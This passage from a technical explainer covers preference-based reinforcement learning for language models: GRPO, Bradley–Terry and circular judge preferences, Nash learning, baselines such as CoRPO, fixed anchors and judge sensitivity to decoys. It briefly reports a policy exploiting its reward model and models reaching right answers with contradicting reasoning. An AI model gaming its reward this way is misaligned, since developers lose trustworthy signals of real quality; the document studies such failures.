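where η is the step size and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive this rule for language models from a classic online-learning algorithm called Hedge. A GRPO step only approximates it. If each answer had its own adjustable parameter, a plain gradient step would also scale each answer's push by its probability, as Gao and colleagues' formula shows. In a language model the answers share parameters too, so reinforcing one changes the probabilities of others.

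### When one quality scale explains the verdicts

The standard model of a consistent but noisy judge is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a quality q(y), and the chance of winning depends only on the difference:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1/(1 + exp(q(y′) − q(y)))

Equal answers each win half the time. An advantage of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and two points give 88%.

Suppose a policy has three possible replies to the customer with the late parcel: a good one with quality 2, a middling one with quality 1 and a poor one with quality 0. It writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so their expected win rates are 0.76, 0.57 and 0.35. With η = 1, the idealized update gives:

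| Step | Good | Middling | Poor | Win rate of the middling reply | Average quality | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The average quality rises at every step while the average win rate stays the same. Training first reinforces the middling reply because it beats most of what the policy writes. By step 3 its win rate has fallen below 1/2, so training starts to suppress it.

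This holds for any choice of numbers. Under Bradley–Terry, a better answer has a higher win rate against any mix of opponents, so the update always multiplies its probability by a larger factor. The probability of writing an answer above any given quality threshold therefore never falls, so step 4 of the argument is wrong for a Bradley–Terry judge.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows what training a model to beat other samples leads to when a single reward decides every comparison. The paper compares this training with repeated best-of-N, in which a developer draws N answers, trains the model to imitate the best one, and repeats. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, repeated best-of-N converges to a policy that also solves the win-rate game and puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. In practice, training can only reinforce answers that the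 policy samples, and if every reply in a group fails the customer, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage.

"Quality" here means whatever scale the judge's verdicts follow. If a judge favors padded answers, the same reasoning guarantees more padding. The results in Tournament-GRPO are consistent with this. With all-pairs win rates as the reward, the model's benchmark score rose from 32.1 to 46.3 after 600 steps and to 50.6 after 1,100. But Qwen2.5-72B was both the judge during training and the scorer for the benchmark. The result shows improvement by that judge's standards on new prompts, and another judge or a human reader might find less improvement.

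*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that even with a single quality scale, winning often and having high average quality are different goals. Suppose one policy always writes replies of quality 1, while another writes a reply of quality 10 three times in ten and one of quality 0 otherwise. The second has three times the average quality, but under a Bradley-Terry model, where the chance of winning depends on the quality gap, the first wins 51% of their direct comparisons. A win-rate reward would favour the first policy, because beating an opponent by ten points earns little more than beating it by three. The conflict disappears if the model can learn to write the quality-10 reply every time, since that maximizes both.

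### When preferences run in a circle

A judge that weighs several criteria may have preferences that no single quality score can reproduce. Suppose three replies rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on warmth; and C, A, B on brevity. A judge that prefers whichever reply wins on at least two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Let the judge prefer the winner of each of these pairs with probability 0.7, and let the policy write A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected win rates are

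- A: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.52
- B: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44
- C: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.54

C has the highest win rate because it beats A, the most common reply. As C spreads, B becomes more successful, because B beats C. Then A does well against B, and the cycle starts again. With η = 5, the shares develop like this:

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
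| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 13 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

With very small steps, the shares would return exactly to their starting values. With larger steps, the swings grow each round, and C's share falls to 2% by step 13. In real training, the policy might by then stop sampling C altogether. A would then take over permanently, even though the judge prefers C to A.

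Comparing each new checkpoint (saved copy of the model) with several older ones, including the starting model, can reveal a cycle that comparing it only with the previous one would miss. The policy at step 5 beats the one at step 0 in 52% of comparisons, step 8 beats step 5 in 55%, and step 13 beats step 8 in 55%, but step 13 beats step 0 in only 49%.

Gao and colleagues show that the part of the GRPO update that comes from one answer's gain being another's loss is a rotation, not the gradient of any function of the policy. Following a gradient could not produce a cycle, because the function would rise throughout and so could not return to its starting value. The rotation does not prove that the policy will cycle, since the update has the same form under Bradley–Terry preferences, where quality still rises.

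### A policy that no other policy beats

When preferences cycle, there may be no best answer, but there is always a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is called the *von Neumann winner*, and *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses it as the goal of learning from arbitrary preferences. If one answer beats every other, the von Neumann winner always gives that answer. In the example, it gives A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, and every opponent wins exactly half its comparisons against it. When both players use it, they are at a Nash equilibrium of the constant-sum game, meaning neither can do better by changing policy alone.

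Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture can represent divided opinion better than a single score. They imagine three groups, each with a firm preference between one pair of three answers and no preference between the other pairs. Together, the preferences form a cycle. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores one answer slightly above the rest, and a policy that maximizes that reward gives only that answer. With groups of 30%, 35% and 35%, the equilibrium instead gives the three answers with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, and small changes in group size shift these probabilities only slightly.

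The equal mixture of A, B and C ensures only that no fixed rival can exploit the policy. That doesn't necessarily make the answers better, because a customer with a late parcel receives a single reply, and each reply still loses to one of the other two in 70% of their comparisons. A developer who cares most about accuracy should tell the judge to prioritize it, which may remove the cycle.

Several methods look for the von Neumann winner by self-play, training a policy against its own answers. Swamy and colleagues reward an answer with its win rate against other samples from the policy, much as all-pairs GRPO does. They prove that if the learning algorithm meets a standard condition, the average of the policies from all training steps approaches the von Neumann winner. Using this average policy means picking a past step at random and answering with the policy from that step.

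The example shows that the average policy can be harder to beat than the latest one. Averaged over steps 0 to 12, the shares of A, B and C are 0.26, 0.40 and 0.33, and no opponent beats this mixture in more than 51.4% of comparisons. Against the policy of step 10 alone, an opponent that always gives A wins 64%. Smaller steps and longer training would bring the average closer to equal thirds, but the policy itself would still not settle there.

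Swamy and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a simulated four-legged robot. They set up circular preferences over its walking direction, so that each direction lost to the directions just ahead of it. During training, the robot's final positions swept out full circles. In a simpler test with three options, their self-play method found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while a method that first fitted a reward model typically chose one option. When a true reward decided the comparisons, self-play learned at least as well as the reward-model method. When they flipped some verdicts at random, self-play did noticeably worse in some environments, perhaps because a fitted reward model averages out errors.

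These were control tasks, and keeping every past version of a large language model would be expensive. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the exponential update to language models in rounds. In each round, the previous policy generates several answers per prompt, a small preference model estimates how often each one beats the others, and training adjusts their probabilities accordingly. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by more than 11 points, to 28.5%. GPT-4-Turbo was not the opponent in training, so learning to beat its own samples also made the model better at beating an outside one, at least according to the benchmark's judge.

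### What a penalty for leaving the starting model adds

The penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref, usually measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. One reason for the penalty is that a preference model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, as *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains. In the win-rate game the penalty has a second effect. Munos and colleagues prove that it leaves exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

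π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty and w(y) is the win rate against the equilibrium policy itself.

In the circular example, if the starting shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 serve as the reference, a penalty with β = 0.1 puts the equilibrium at about 0.45, 0.24 and 0.31, a compromise between the starting model and equal thirds. This gives training a definite stopping point, but an opponent that always gives C would beat the resulting policy in 54% of comparisons. A heavier penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting shares, whatever the judge prefers.

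A unique equilibrium does not guarantee that training reaches it. Munos and colleagues note that with ordinary self-play the policy may keep cycling. Their method, Nash-MD, draws the opponent's answers from a blend of the current policy and the starting model. The final policy then approaches the equilibrium without averaging over past versions. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), so halving the penalty weight β quadruples this bound. The proof assumes that training can set each answer's probability separately.

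Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study the harder case in which answers share parameters. They analyse RLOO with groups of two, a pairwise judge and a KL penalty, which is close to GRPO in practice. They prove that the final policy converges if the penalty is large enough. They do not know whether small penalties cause instability or are just not covered by the proof, but in a synthetic game, several methods without extra stabilization, including this one, made uneven progress. To stabilize training, they add a second penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the policy. On a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the stabilized version beat the plain one in 56% of comparisons under a judge that was not used in training.

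Munos and colleagues also compared opponents in a summarization experiment. A model trained to beat the fixed starting model beat it in 94.3% of comparisons, as judged by the language model PaLM 2. A model trained by self-play beat the starting model in 98.3% and the first model in 79%. Training a model against its own improving samples therefore worked better than training it against a fixed opponent, even for beating that opponent. Mixing a little of the starting model into the opponent helped further, and the best model trained this way won 59% of its comparisons with plain self-play. The researchers did not tune the settings of each method, so the smaller gaps may not be reliable.

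### GRPO with groups of two

The win-rate objective also appears where no judge compares anything. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse the original GRPO formula for groups of two. With only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation leaves nothing but which one scored higher: scores of 9 and 3 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do scores of 6.1 and 6.0. If there are no ties, the expected reward term is

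2 · P(π ≻ π_old) − 1

This is the win-rate objective up to constants, and it matches the preference part of Nash learning. It applies even when the scores come from a pointwise judge. If each answer's score is fixed, the implied preferences cannot form a cycle. In very large groups, GRPO instead maximizes the average score divided by the spread of scores, so the size of the gaps between scores matters again.

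The penalty in GRPO differs from the one in Nash learning. Vojnovic and Yun show that near a resting point it acts like the reverse KL divergence, which measures the distance from the starting model to the policy instead of the other way round. For a question with two possible answers, a and b, they solve for the policy at which training stops:

π(a) = ½ · [1 − β/γ + √((1 − β/γ)² + 4(β/γ) · π_ref(a))]

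Here a is the preferred answer, and γ is the probability that a beats b minus the probability that b beats a.

The formula shows that training can strongly amplify a modest preference. Suppose a judge compares two answers, the starting model gives one of them, a, with probability 0.1, and β is 0.04, which the paper lists as the default in a widely used training library. If a always wins, the trained policy gives it 96% of the time. If a wins 70% of comparisons, the policy still gives it 91% of the time. If a wins 52%, the penalty limits that figure to 32%.

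### How often judges' preferences really cycle

A circle in a single set of verdicts is weak evidence of circular preferences, because noise produces circles too. If a judge tosses a coin for each of the three pairs among three answers, two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so a circle appears 25% of the time. A group of eight answers contains 56 such triples, so coin tosses would produce 14 circles on average. A Bradley–Terry judge that prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.7 each would return a circle 15% of the time, and the circular judge in the example would return one 37% of the time.

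The expected update depends on how likely the judge is to prefer each answer in a pair, so circles caused by noise average out while systematic ones persist. Telling them apart requires judging each pair many times. It also requires showing each pair in both orders, because position bias alone can create a circle. If a judge always picks the first answer and sees A before B, B before C and C before A, each answer wins once.

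When whole models are compared, the measured circles have tiny margins. Munos and colleagues had PaLM 2 compare 14 summarization models with one another. One model, trained with Nash-MD, beat all 13 others, and circles appeared only among models that were almost tied. For example, a conventionally trained model beat the self-play model in 51.1% of comparisons, the self-play model beat a third model in 51.2%, and the third beat the conventional one in 51.0%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Tiapkin and colleagues' comparison of four models contains no circles.

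Comparing whole models can hide circular preferences among individual answers, because a circle on one prompt may cancel out an opposite circle on another. GRPO ranks answers to one prompt, so these tables do not show how often circles occur within a training group. Wu and colleagues mention two indirect signs that a single scale is too simple. Psychologists have long reported circular choices in people, and Munos and colleagues found that a joint model, which takes both answers as input, can predict preferences more accurately than a Bradley–Terry reward model, which scores each answer separately. But the joint model may be more accurate because it detects differences that separate scoring misses, even if the preferences contain no circles.

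The strength of the preferences also determines whether a circle matters. In the example, each reply beats the next with probability 0.7, which is 0.2 above an even chance, and the policy goes round in about 13 steps. If the probability were 0.51, as among the near-tied models, going round would take about 20 times as many steps. A circle that weak would hardly affect a short training run, but one as strong as the example's could determine which reply the final checkpoint is most likely to give.

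## When the best answer in the group is still bad

Suppose the shop refunds the delivery fee on late parcels, but all four replies in a group tell the customer that no refund is possible. A pairwise judge still has to pick a winner in every pair, and it prefers the politer replies. A pointwise judge also scores each reply out of 10, with a pass mark of 6, and fails all four.

| Reply | Separate score | Win rate | Dr. GRPO, from scores | GRPO, from scores or win rates |
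|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3/3 | +1.5 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 | +0.5 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 1 | 0/3 | −1.5 | −1.34 |

Training makes replies 1 and 2 more likely, although both misinform the customer. Four excellent replies with the same win rates would get the same GRPO advantages, because win rates don't show whether every reply failed. The separate scores do show this, but the training program removes that information when it subtracts the mean.

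### The case against reinforcing failures

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a failed answer should never get a positive advantage. In an early batch of one GRPO run, 18% of the answers were failures with positive advantages. In one example, a failed answer with a reward of −1 belonged to a group that averaged −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125. A group of eight has that average if seven answers get −1 and one gets −2, in which case GRPO reinforces seven failures because the eighth is worse.

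Their remedy, correctness-relative policy optimization (CoRPO), puts a floor under the baseline:

b = max(T, m)

where T is the lowest reward that counts as correct and m is the group mean. In the parcel example, T is 6 and the mean is only 2.5, so the four advantages become −2, −3, −4 and −5. Once the group mean rises above T, CoRPO uses the mean as GRPO does, and correct answers compete with one another.

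Garg and colleagues give a second reason for the floor. The mean of a few samples falls below the policy's true average reward about half the time, which makes every advantage in the group too high. They consider this more harmful than the opposite error because the policy may converge too early on whatever answers it happened to sample.

CoRPO can't fix win-rate rewards because it needs a reward whose value means the same thing in every group. All-pairs win rates average 1/2 in every group, so a threshold of 1/2 or less never takes effect. A threshold of 0.8 would penalize as many answers in a group of excellent replies as in a group of terrible ones, if the judge ranks both groups consistently.

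In the experiments, the model being trained was itself a judge. It read a question with one right and one wrong solution and rated each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. Rating the right solution higher earned 0.5 or 1, depending on the gap, and anything else earned −1 or −2, so T was 0. A program computed these rewards from known labels, so the experiments don't test rewards from a judge model. Garg and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on either coding or maths and tested them on both. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts and the share of items the model got right at least once in 16.

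| Trained on | Tested on | Average, GRPO | Average, CoRPO | At least once, GRPO | At least once, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it trained on and slightly better on the other, which Garg and colleagues interpret as better generalization. But these differences could easily be luck, because the maths test has only 157 items and the coding test 196. The rise from 88.8% to 90.1% is two items, and the rise from 83.4% to 83.9% is one.

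CoRPO also learned more slowly at first. Halfway through training on code, it solved 75.6% of the difficult coding problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end the two were nearly equal, because CoRPO had risen to 80.9% and GRPO had fallen to 81.7%.

### What a higher baseline changes

When answers are scored separately, subtracting a different constant from the rewards leaves the expected update unchanged, even for failed answers. Suppose a policy gives a right answer with probability 0.1, a near miss with probability 0.4 and a bad answer with probability 0.5, and the rewards are 1, −1 and −2. The average reward is −1.3. The near miss has an advantage of +0.3 measured from that average and −1 measured from a threshold of 0, but the policy's expected update is the same in both cases.

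If each answer has its own adjustable logit (the number that determines its probability), drawing the near miss moves its logit by 0.6 times the advantage. Drawing another answer moves it by −0.4 times that answer's advantage. The average push on the near miss is then

- with a baseline of −1.3: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.7) × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 2.3 × (−0.4) = +0.12
- with a baseline of 0: 0.4 × (−1) × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−2) × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 1 × (−0.4) = +0.12

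With the baseline at 0, CoRPO pushes down the probability of every near miss that the policy samples. But it pushes each bad answer down twice as hard, and some of the probability that the bad answer loses goes to the near miss. So although CoRPO guarantees a negative advantage for each sampled failure, a failure can still become more common if the policy's other answers are mostly worse.

CoRPO's baseline is T or the group mean, whichever is higher. Raising one answer's reward by a point therefore raises the baseline by 1/K when the mean is above T, and leaves it unchanged when the mean is below T. Averaged over possible groupmates, the gap between two answers' advantages is between (K − 1)/K and 1 times the gap between their rewards. In a group of eight, the gap shrinks by at most an eighth. The expected CoRPO update is thus almost the same as Dr. GRPO's, as long as training uses every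 group. Any large difference between the two methods must come from something other than the expected update.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested a simple learner on three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting it with a strong preference for the worst. It compared a baseline that was too low with one that was too high by the same amount, which made the updates equally noisy. Some runs with the low baseline settled permanently on the option worth 0.7, while all 15 runs with the high baseline found the best option. When the learner draws few samples, a low baseline reinforces whichever options it happens to draw, making it more likely to draw them again. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that curbing this early commitment may matter more than reducing noise.

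These results support using high baselines rather than low ones, but they don't show that the group mean is too low. The group mean estimates the policy's true average reward, and when Chung and colleagues used that true average as the baseline, the learner also found the best option. They also used natural policy gradient, a variant that makes very large updates after rare choices and gets stuck more easily than plain policy gradient.

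Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, compared a fixed baseline with the group mean. Each answer earned 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so the group mean was never below 0 and GRPO could never give a wrong answer a positive advantage. The rule with the fixed baseline gave +1 to every right answer and −1 to every wrong one. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved 25.5% of them before training.

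| Group size | GRPO | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

On average, both rules push towards right answers. At a success rate of 25% and a group size of four, the fixed rule's expected push is 1.4 times as strong, which hardly explains a gap of 45 points. Nie and colleagues attribute the gap to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which give GRPO no learning signal. In one GRPO run with groups of four, 55% of the groups were all wrong and another 15% all right. The fixed rule lowered the probability of every answer in the all-wrong groups, which raised the probability of answers the policy had not sampled, including right ones. Larger groups closed most of the gap. On MATH-500, a harder test, the fixed rule scored 29.3% with groups of eight, against 32.3% for the other rule, so its advantage may not extend beyond easy problems.

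If GRPO's clipping limit is 20%, a positive advantage stops having an effect once the answer's probability has risen by 20%, and a negative one once it has fallen by 20%. A higher baseline that turns an advantage of +0.3 into −1 therefore changes which limit applies. That change can't explain the CoRPO results, because Garg and colleagues made only one update per batch, and the limits matter only from the second update on.

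In the group with seven rewards of −1 and one of −2, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it raises the seven positive advantages from +0.125 to +0.38. Dividing CoRPO's advantages would be riskier, because they stay large when all the answers fail in nearly the same way. In this group, the seven answers would get −3.0 and the last one −6.0.

Many training programs drop groups in which all rewards are equal. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean of the remaining groups is a biased estimate of the policy's success rate, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. For a question that the policy gets right 10% of the time, their formula gives an average baseline of 0.18 in groups of eight. This bias matters less than it seems to, because the dropped groups would have contributed nothing under GRPO. Dropping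 them changes how much weight a question gets, but not the direction of its expected update. CoRPO would learn from a group of eight equal failures, because its fixed threshold would give each a negative advantage. Garg and colleagues dropped such groups too, and so gave up part of the signal that the threshold provides.

### Better failures as stepping stones

Some researchers deliberately reinforce wrong solutions. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a judge compare each wrong solution with a correct one and find the first mistake. The reward grows with the share of steps before that mistake, which is three fifths if the mistake is in the fourth of five steps. When every solution in a group is wrong, those that went wrong latest get positive advantages, which CoRPO would forbid. With models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, this method raised average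 performance across nine reasoning benchmarks, though it did not improve performance on every one.

Penalizing every failure can also weaken learning from correct answers. In experiments with eight answers per maths question, *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that right answers gained the least probability on questions where the wrong answers were partly right. A nearly correct solution shares most of its steps with a correct one, so making it less likely can also hold down the probability of the correct one.

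Whether reinforcing the least bad answer helps therefore depends on why it is less bad. A solution with four sound steps out of five is close to a correct one, but a polite reply that falsely denies the refund is no closer to the truth than a rude one. A judge that compares overall quality may not distinguish progress toward a correct answer from an improvement in tone.

### A fixed opponent from outside

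Comparing every answer with one fixed anchor restores a standard that doesn't depend on the group. The average reward can rise as the policy improves, because the anchor stays the same. If all four wrong replies lose to an anchor that states the refund rule correctly, all get 0 and training reinforces none of them. The anchor has to come from outside the current policy, unlike the greedy answer in ArenaRL, which changes as the policy changes.

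The signal weakens when the policy beats the anchor almost always or almost never, because a group of only wins or only losses carries no signal. If the policy wins half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are like this. If it wins 95% of the time, 66% of groups contain only wins, and at 99% the figure is 92%.

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested anchors of different strengths when training a 7-billion-parameter model to write long texts. An answer earned 1 for beating the anchor, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. They trained mainly with PPO, but a GRPO version performed about as well, and the reward has the same weakness under both.

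| Source of the anchors | Score on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No further training | 83.71 |
| The model itself, before this training | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available answer to each prompt | 82.51 |

In this test, an anchor that was too strong did far more damage than one that was too weak. Training against the best answers left the model worse than before, which Lei and colleagues attribute to how rarely it won early in training. They also report that the model soon beat its own earlier answers so often that it stopped learning from them, but its final score with those anchors was only 0.18 points below the highest.

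To keep the comparisons close, Lei and colleagues prepared a list of answers to each prompt, ordered from weakest to strongest. Whenever the policy beat the current anchor, the next answer on the list replaced it. The policy trained on this schedule averaged 84.49 on three writing benchmarks, compared with 83.41 for training without a schedule and 82.17 before training. But a single lucky verdict can move a prompt to a harder anchor. The schedule also makes the reward harder to interpret, since a steady win rate could mean either no progress or progress against stronger anchors. To tell the difference, a developer would have to track which anchors the policy has beaten.

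Preparing the prompts and anchors took about $609 in fees for other models and 76 hours of GPU time. The judge then cost about $54 per training run. A single anchor requires only K judge calls per group, but someone has to supply good answers first.

Reflection also had trouble finding anchors of the right strength for Beam. Anchors that were too easy gave almost no signal from the start, and those from mid-sized models became too easy by the end of training. The company also checked whether the anchors' factual claims were correct and up to date. For each prompt, it used the first candidate that passed, and it dropped the 2.6% of prompts that had no passing candidate. Without this check, a reply could repeat an anchor's wrong refund rule and still win by being more polite. Even with a fixed anchor, Beam's first training recipe collapsed when the policy learned to exploit the reward model.

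One practical advantage is that position bias can largely cancel out. Reflection kept the anchor in the same position, either first or second, for all answers to a given prompt. If the judge favours the first position by the same amount in every comparison, the bias raises or lowers all rewards in the group equally, and subtracting the mean removes it.

Even with an anchor, a reply's advantage still depends on the rest of its group. Reflection turns its judge's five verdicts into rewards from 0 to 1. Suppose those rewards are evenly spaced, and the judge rates two of a group's four wrong replies worse than the anchor and the other two much worse. The replies earn 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the first two get positive advantages. CoRPO's floor could prevent this, because a tie with the anchor can serve as a pass mark, which a win rate among groupmates doesn't provide. Without such a floor, when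 every reply in a group is wrong, an anchor stops training from reinforcing any of them only if they all get the same verdict.

### Checking correctness before ranking

For questions with a known answer, a program can separate right answers from wrong ones before a judge compares them. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) does this for questions about images. Its method, Groupwise Ranking Reward, addresses solutions whose final answer is right but doesn't follow from the reasoning. In one case the model derived −11 and then gave 10, the correct answer. A reward based only on the final answer gives this the same score as a sound solution.

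The judge reads all the correct answers to a question in one message and ranks them, with ties allowed. The program converts the ranking into each answer's win rate against the other correct answers, counting a tie as half a win, and subtracts the average win rate. This gives a ranking reward between −0.5 and +0.5, which the program adds to the 1 point for correctness. Wrong answers get 0.

Suppose four of eight answers are right, and the judge ranks one first, ties two in the middle and puts one last. Their win rates are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The group mean is 0.5, which gives them Dr. GRPO advantages of +1, +0.5, +0.5 and 0, while the four wrong answers each get −0.5. A wrong answer can never get a higher reward than a right one, and it can never get a positive advantage. But if more than half the group is right, a right answer ranked alone in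 last place gets a negative advantage. If six of eight are right, its advantage is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The judge can therefore suppress right answers, and ranking errors do more harm as the policy improves.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with four different rewards and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. The last column counts an answer only if it is right and a separate judge finds that the reasoning supports it.

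| Reward | Right answers | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Correctness only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Correctness plus scores for each reasoning step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Correctness plus a pointwise judge | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Groupwise Ranking Reward | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Under the correctness-only reward, the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning peaked at about 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps, then fell to 47.4% by step 140. Over the later part of training, the share of all answers whose reasoning contradicted the conclusion rose from 6% to 19%. Such contradictions also became more common in a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. On open-ended questions, correctness-only training and the ranking reward both reached 44.7% accuracy, but 14.7% of answers were inconsistent under correctness-only training, compared with 2.8% under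 the ranking reward.

The size of the problem depends on the training data and may also vary between runs. In a separate comparison, training on text-only school maths lowered inconsistency from 5.0% to 3.4%, while training on the usual image questions raised it to 8.2%. That increase still left it at less than half the 19% in the main experiment.

The ranking reward's lead over the pointwise judge averaged 2.4 points across five benchmarks. Much of this gap comes from WeMath, where the ranking reward scored 70.8% and the pointwise judge 63.8%. Across the other four, the average gap is 1.3 points. The formula for converting ranks into rewards mattered little. Four formulas scored between 53.2% and 54.7%, all above the pointwise result.

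Comparison may not explain the gain, because the ranking judge saw the correct answer and the pointwise judge did not. The pointwise judge also awarded up to 1 point to any answer, right or wrong, so in an all-wrong group the pointwise version reinforced the most plausible failures, while the ranking version gave every answer 0. A fair test of comparison would give the pointwise judge the correct answer and let it score only correct solutions.

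The same difference affects Jia and colleagues' test of reward stability. They took 500 prompts with eight answers each, assigned rewards to the same answers four times, and measured how much each answer's reward varied. The average variance was 0.026 with the pointwise judge and 0.016 with ranking, a reduction of 37.6%. But the ranking method always gives a wrong answer 0, so that answer's variance is zero by design. If only half the answers were right, the ranked ones would have had an average variance of 0.032, more than under pointwise judging. Ranking was steadier for the answers it judged only if at least 62% of all the answers were right.

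Ranking a group takes at most one judge call instead of eight, but checking correctness first leaves many groups without any signal. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that, with groups of 16, nearly 45% of groups had no right answers early in training and about 35% still had none at the end. A group with a single right answer gets the correctness signal but no ranking. When several answers are right, the ranking only compares them with each other, so the best of eight correct but poorly argued solutions still earns a bonus unless the judge declares a tie.

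The method also needs a criterion that a program can check. For the late parcel, the program might check whether the reply states the refund rule correctly. A judge would still compare the tone and clarity of the replies that pass.

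## How the other candidates change a judge's verdict

A listwise judge reads several replies in one message, so its choice between two of them can depend on a third. Suppose a judge reads replies A, B and C to the customer with the late parcel and picks A. Then a fourth reply, D, joins the message. D is curt and gets the refund rule wrong, and the judge ranks it below both A and B. A fair judge should still pick A. The economist Amartya Sen stated this requirement in 1971 as *condition α*. If w(S) is the winner from a set of answers S, then after adding an answer d,

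w(S ∪ {d}) must be either w(S) or d

*Candidate-set sensitivity* means that a judge's choice between two answers changes with the other answers it sees. Without this sensitivity, adding a new answer to the set can make that answer win, but it can't change the winner from A to B.

### Fifty worse images and fifty near-copies

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, measured this effect in judges that compare generated images. For each of 300 prompts, they started with nine images that people had ranked and used the top three as A, B and C. Then they added a fourth image and asked the judge to pick the best of the four.

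A strong fourth image might give a judge a good reason to weigh A and B differently, so the experiment added only decoys, which were images that the same judge rated worse than both. Each decoy scored at least one point below A and B when the judge rated it alone, and it lost to both in two-image comparisons, whichever image came first. Some decoys were poor images for the same prompt, and others were images for a different prompt.

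A close decision can flip for trivial reasons, so a changed winner proves little by itself. For comparison, Chang and colleagues created up to fifty near-identical copies of one decoy by shifting it a pixel or slightly changing its brightness or compression. They also tried the same number of different decoys, one at a time, and recorded whether the winner stayed the same throughout. The table gives the share of prompts where the winner changed.

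| Judge | Different decoys | Copies of one decoy | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 |

The decoys almost never won, but they changed which of A, B and C did. For one prompt, 34 of the 50 decoys moved the 8B judge's pick from A to C, while none of the 50 copies did.

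These percentages count a prompt if even one of the fifty decoys changed the winner, so they overstate the effect of a single groupmate. With the 8B judge, a single decoy changed the usual winner in 7.2% of cases, and a single copy did so in 2.0%. The mere presence of a fourth image can also affect the verdict. When one was added to a message that had shown only A, B and C, this judge's pick moved to another contender in 26.8% of cases for a decoy, 26.2% for a copy and 22.4% for a plain grey square. Since GRPO groups have a fixed size, the effect of replacing one answer with another matters more in training than the effect of adding one.

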